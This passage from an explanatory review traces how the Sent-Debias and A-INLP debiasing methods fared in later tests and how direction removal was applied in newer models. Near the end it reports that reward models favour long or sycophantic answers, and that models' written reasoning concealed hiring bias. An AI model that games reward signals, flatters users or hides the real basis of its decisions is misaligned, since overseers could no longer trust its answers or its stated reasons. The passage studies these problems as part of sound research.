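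On gender, the stereotype score fell only from 62.67 to 60.56, about a sixth of the distance to 50, while the LM score dropped by 1.6 points. This weaker result is probably the more reliable one, because gender has many more natural contexts, and StereoSet has 40 target terms for it.

### Human ratings

Five annotators rated completions of prompts about religion on a scale from 1 to 5. Average fairness rose only slightly, from 3.93 for GPT-2 to 4.00 for A-INLP, while clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93 and content from 4.99 to 4.93. The average gap in fairness between completions of the same prompt with different religions fell by about a fifth, from 0.74 to 0.59. A-INLP thus reduced differences in how the text treated religions more than it improved overall fairness.

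The near-perfect ratings for content are surprising given some of the samples. For one prompt about a Jewish person, GPT-2 produced "a threat to British values". A-INLP instead described an "ardent gardener who loved floral essences of fermented soy flavour and alcohol", which avoids the stereotype but makes little sense. Yang, Yi and colleagues later reported in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) that annotators rated A-INLP's fluency at 2.03 out of 5, against 4.03 for GPT-2.

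The samples also link local to global bias. Once A-INLP had corrected the first sensitive word in a sentence, the rest tended to show less bias even without further edits. This makes sense because the model conditions each word on the words before it, but the evidence is a handful of examples.

The method takes little time to run. Preparing the projection took 740 seconds, and generating a sentence of about 25 words took 1.21 seconds, up from 1.12.

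### Failures and limits

The most serious failure described in the paper's appendix came from full projection (α = 1), which made many rare and irrelevant words probable and sensible ones less so. GPT-2's context vector has similar dot products with many words, and the softmax exponentiates those products, so small changes to the vector can greatly change the words' probabilities. Raising one word's dot product by 3, for example, makes it about 20 times more likely relative to the others. Liang and colleagues introduced the mixing weight to limit this problem.

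They attribute another part of the damage to the classifier's training data. Contexts about men and women differ in more than gender, and the projection also removes some of those other differences. The team also tried to find biased contexts with a subspace computed from whole contexts, similar to the approach in Sent-Debias. This subspace was much harder to estimate than one computed from single words, and the results varied more.

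The paper assesses A-Subspace differently in its main text and its appendix. The main text calls it "another effective version" of the approach, with better fairness and little effect on language ability. The appendix also reports little effect on language ability, but describes the method as "not that effective at improving fairness" because it barely changes the scores of most words. Both descriptions can be true if the method improves fairness only slightly. The appendix is the safer guide for choosing between the methods because it explains why the gain is limited.

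Liang and colleagues acknowledge strong trade-offs between fairness and performance. They add that their word lists and classifiers largely reflect one view of bias, which may not carry over to other cultures, regions or periods. They also warn that A-INLP removes only some of the bias in a model and does not guarantee that the model is safe to use in the real world.

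## Independent tests and later use of the two methods

Other researchers soon used Sent-Debias and A-INLP as baselines for newer methods, and ran tests that Liang and colleagues had not. The broadest comparison is *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), who applied five techniques for reducing gender, racial and religious bias to BERT, its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-2. The five techniques, chosen partly for their popularity, included Sent-Debias, run with Liang's code, and plain INLP, but not A-INLP.

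### Sent-Debias on BERT and GPT-2

Liang and colleagues had tried Sent-Debias only on the sentence encoders BERT and ELMo, so GPT-2 was a new kind of target. Besides SEAT and StereoSet, Meade's team used CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired sentences such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions". Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is again the ideal. These are the results for gender:

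| Measure | BERT before | BERT after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SEAT effect size (ideal 0) | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.113 | 0.251 |
| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 60.28 | 59.37 | 62.65 | 56.05 |
| CrowS-Pairs score (ideal 50) | 57.25 | 52.29 | 56.87 | 56.11 |
| StereoSet LM score (ideal 100) | 84.17 | 84.20 | 91.01 | 87.43 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 4.47 | 4.48 | 30.16 | 65.49 |

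The perplexities of the two models are not comparable, because BERT fills in blanks instead of predicting the next word.

The SEAT result on BERT replicated fairly well. Liang and colleagues had reported a drop from 0.354 to 0.256, or 28%, and Meade's team found a drop of 30%. One of the reversals also recurred, with the career and family test using gendered terms going from 0.090 to −0.298.

The starting scores (0.354 and 0.620) probably differ so much because the teams turned BERT's output into sentence vectors differently. BERT produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Meade's team averaged the token vectors from the last layer, but a common alternative is to use only the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence. SEAT scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the sentence vectors were computed the same way, though each team's before-and-after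 comparison still holds.

None of the six SEAT tests found significant gender bias in GPT-2 before debiasing, and five of the six scores moved further from zero afterward. Meade and colleagues take the original near-zero scores as a reason to doubt SEAT, since StereoSet does show a stereotype preference in the same model.

Whether Sent-Debias helped GPT-2 or BERT more also depended on the benchmark. On StereoSet, GPT-2 improved by 6.6 points and BERT by less than one. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT improved by 5 points and GPT-2 by less than one.

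Sent-Debias worked less well for race, which Liang and colleagues had not tested. It brought the StereoSet score closer to 50 in all four models for gender and for religion, but only in GPT-2 for race. This may be because the word list for race includes the triplet "africa, america, china", whose words differ in much more than the group they stand for.

Plain INLP gave similarly uneven results. It cut BERT's mean SEAT effect for gender to 0.204, further than Sent-Debias did, but raised BERT's perplexity from 4.47 to 6.15. On GPT-2, it slightly worsened the StereoSet score for religion, from 63.26 to 63.95. This is relevant to A-INLP's best result, because plain INLP alone had brought that score to 50.16 in the ICML paper. However, Liang and colleagues ran 50 rounds of projection for religion, while Meade's team ran only 10 on GPT-2 because more rounds proved unstable.

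### How a worse model can look fairer

A model that guesses at random gets a perfect stereotype score, so damaging a model can make it look less biased. This may have happened to GPT-2, whose perplexity more than doubled after Sent-Debias.

A rough calculation suggests that random errors do not fully explain the drop in the stereotype score. The LM score fell by 3.6 of the 41 points that separated it from chance. If the edit made some of GPT-2's answers random and left the rest unchanged, about 9% of them would have become random. That would lower the stereotype score only from 62.65 to about 61.5, but the actual score was 56.05. However, the edit could have affected some kinds of choice more than others. Choosing between "soft" and "determined" is a finer judgement than ruling out "fish", so an edit could make the first choice more random without affecting the second.

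For the same reason, StereoSet's LM score is a lenient check. The ICAT score, which combines the two scores, rises from about 68 to 77, a clear success by that measure, but perplexity on Wikipedia text gets worse. Meade's team reported perplexity only for the gender edits, so it is unclear whether GPT-2's gains on race and religion also came with worse perplexity.

Another problem with CrowS-Pairs is that it has only 105 pairs on religion. Each pair is worth almost a full point, and a model that chose at random would score between about 40 and 60 in 95% of trials. Sent-Debias lowered GPT-2's religion score from 62.86 to 35.24, meaning it preferred the stereotype in 37 pairs instead of 66. Random choices would rarely produce a score this low, so the edit seems to have created a preference for anti-stereotypes. On StereoSet, however, the edited model still preferred stereotypes, scoring 59.62.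 Meade and colleagues caution against drawing many conclusions from either benchmark alone.

They found that debiasing did little harm to the models' performance on other language tasks. BERT's average on GLUE, a collection of such tasks, rose from 77.74 to 77.81, and GPT-2's fell from 73.01 to 72.63. Unlike Liang and colleagues, who had found a larger loss on movie reviews, they fine-tuned the models after debiasing. They suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever it needs for the task. If so, the model could also relearn stereotypes.

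Overall, they preferred Self-Debias, which does not change the vectors. It prompts the model to write something discriminatory, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real output. It improved the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for all three kinds of bias, and raised GPT-2's perplexity only to 31.9.

### Stereotypes that survive Sent-Debias

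In *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024) checked Sent-Debias much as Gonen and Goldberg had checked Hard-Debias. They put occupation names into neutral sentences, encoded the sentences with BERT, and trained a small model to predict from each vector people's ratings of how male or female the occupation was. A low prediction error means the stereotype is easy to recover. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 0.0197.

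They used two predictors: a single artificial neuron, which can use only linear information, and a network with three layers of 20 neurons. These are the errors for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA, the grammar task:

| Vectors | Single neuron | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.00677 | 0.00315 |
| After Sent-Debias | 0.00705 | 0.00258 |
| After INLP | 0.01635 | 0.00593 |

The single neuron accounted for about 66% of the variation in ratings before Sent-Debias and 64% after it. The small network did slightly better after debiasing. Both changes are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so Sent-Debias made no detectable difference. The results were similar on the two other tasks and on BERT without fine-tuning.

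Even a linear predictor succeeded after Sent-Debias's linear edit, because the edit removes only a few directions and the predictor can use the rest. INLP's inventors argued that gender information spans hundreds of directions, as *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts. INLP removes many more directions than Sent-Debias, and it stopped the single neuron from recovering most of the ratings. It did not reliably stop the small network, which predicted the ratings on the movie-review task better after INLP than before.

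The test is demanding, perhaps unfairly, because a predictor can learn that people rate nurses as female from any vector that distinguishes a nurse from a mechanic, whether or not the encoder treats nurses as women. Kenneweg and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which trains BERT to give both versions of a gender-swapped sentence the same vector. The best version of that method raised the small network's error on the grammar task to 0.01310. Still, their finding agrees with Liang and colleagues' concession that Sent-Debias leaves some bias behind.

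### A-INLP on new prompts

The most detailed outside test of A-INLP comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, UDDIA. At each word, UDDIA estimates whether the model's prediction leans towards one group. If the lean exceeds a threshold, it adjusts a small set of the network's parameters until the lean is acceptable. The results below are for gender, averaged over simple and more natural prompts, and lower is better throughout:

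| Measure | GPT-2 | A-INLP | UDDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in regard | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.28 |
| Gap in sentiment | 2.84 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| Gap in toxicity | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Local bias (Hellinger distance × 100) | 15.24 | 16.16 | 10.89 |
| Perplexity | 11.35 | 18.40 | 12.66 |
| Seconds per 100 tokens | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.56 |

A-INLP reduced all three kinds of global bias, though it barely changed regard. Yang's team measured local bias with a metric from the ICML paper, and A-INLP scored slightly worse on it than unedited GPT-2. The team still calls A-INLP's reduction of local bias satisfactory, which is true only in comparison with two other baselines, both of which scored around 21.

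Human raters saw more of an improvement. On a scale where 5 is the most biased, three annotators rated GPT-2's text 3.60, A-INLP's 3.04 and UDDIA's 2.88. They also gave A-INLP the very low fluency rating reported above, so part of its improvement over GPT-2 may come from text too garbled to express a stereotype.

Yang's team also found that A-INLP slowed generation by about a third, compared with the 8% Liang and colleagues had measured in the original paper. Yang's team let the method compute its mixing weight at each word because a fixed weight gave unstable perplexity.

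A-INLP did worst on 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead models to produce offensive language. Yang's team selected prompts that mention gender and made a gender-swapped version of each. With a larger version of GPT-2, A-INLP raised perplexity from 24.57 to 87.04. The gap in regard fell from 0.81 to 0.40, but the gap in toxicity between the male and female versions grew from 20.6 to 35.4. Yang and colleagues suspect that the projection failed to generalise to these prompts. This is plausible, since the classifiers behind the projection had done poorly on natural sentences even in the original paper. Liang and colleagues had warned of such trade-offs, but their own StereoSet results showed little sign of damage on this scale.

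### Bias scores and behaviour in use

All of these tests measure vectors, probabilities or short completions. Meade and colleagues note that they did not examine whether any technique reduces harm to people. Recent studies give reason to doubt that one kind of score can substitute for another.

In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on questions whose text does not contain the answer, such as which of two people did something. A biased model answers such questions with a stereotype. Qwen3 hardly ever relied on a stereotype when answering, with a gender bias score of 0.14 (0 is ideal), but it still assigned higher probability to stereotypical sentences, with a StereoSet gender score of 67.54.

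Models that show little bias in a simple test can also show more in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. The résumés were identical except for names that suggested race and gender, and the prompts told the models not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Mistral Small's gap, for example, grew from 2 points to 11.

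Every significant gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. A benchmark of traditional stereotypes would give no reason to expect that direction. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, as it never mentioned race or gender in the biased cases the researchers examined.

### Removing directions in newer models

The two papers' direct influence is clearest in the studies that tested them. Yang and colleagues adopted local bias and cite both papers for how UDDIA, their method, finds group directions. Kenneweg and colleagues cite Sent-Debias on the value of varied natural sentences and build their training pairs as it does. Meade's team reused the religious word triplets from Sent-Debias.

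Later researchers more often credit INLP for the broader idea of deleting an attribute from a model's vectors, and *Fairness Pruning* (2026) calls it the "most cited example". *Acmite* also lists INLP among earlier methods, but its experiments compare only methods from 2024 onwards. The hiring study and the work on reward models below cite INLP but neither of Liang and colleagues' papers. They are evidence about the same kind of edit, but not about the influence of Sent-Debias or A-INLP.

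Karvonen and Marks used such an edit to remove the hiring bias from four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal vectors over texts about each group and took the difference between the two averages as the group direction u. Sent-Debias sets the component along such a direction to zero. Karvonen and Marks instead set it to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

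v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the component averages 5 for men and 3 for women, it is set to 4 in every vector. That is within the model's usual range, whereas 0 would be far from both averages. In early trials, setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit, applied at every layer and every token, reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all cases and usually to below 1. It also worked when an applicant's college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had computed the directions from separate, synthetic texts. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in the smallest.

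This success is consistent with the failure that Kenneweg's team found. Karvonen and Marks wanted a model to make the same decision when only the applicant's group changes. They did not try to stop the model from associating nurses with women, and they expect it may still do so. Their result also concerns allocational harm, which Liang and colleagues had left to future work.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, had much less success with a method closer to Sent-Debias. They used PCA to find a bias direction from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", and subtracted it inside ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted gender, race, religion and profession separately in each model. The StereoSet stereotype score fell in only 35% of runs when they edited one layer and 42.5% when they edited five, while an edit with no systematic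 effect would lower it about half the time.

Their procedure may partly explain this result. They computed the direction from the last layer but applied it to earlier layers, where it may not represent gender. They also describe running PCA on the differences within pairs. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean, and the mean of the differences between "he" and "she" sentences is roughly the gender direction itself. If they did not correct for this, they removed the wrong direction. Centring each gender separately would have ruined Sent-Debias for the same reason.

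Chand and colleagues also measured side effects, which neither of Liang and colleagues' papers had done. Across four techniques, including two that do not use projection, targeting one kind of bias significantly improved the ICAT score for that kind in only 20.6% of experiments and significantly worsened the score for another kind in 31.5% of comparisons.

Researchers have also used direction removal on problems other than social bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Some reward models favour an answer for its length rather than its quality. The team computed a length direction from pairs of concise and wordy answers and removed it from the final layer. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the average strength of the correlation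 between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same edit did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. It could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that some biases overlap too much with useful information for a simple projection to separate them. They suggest that fairness is likely another example, but did not test it.

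Reducing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a chatbot with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has shifted to another feature. Telling them apart requires testing what the model produces after training and tracking several biases at once. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to do so.
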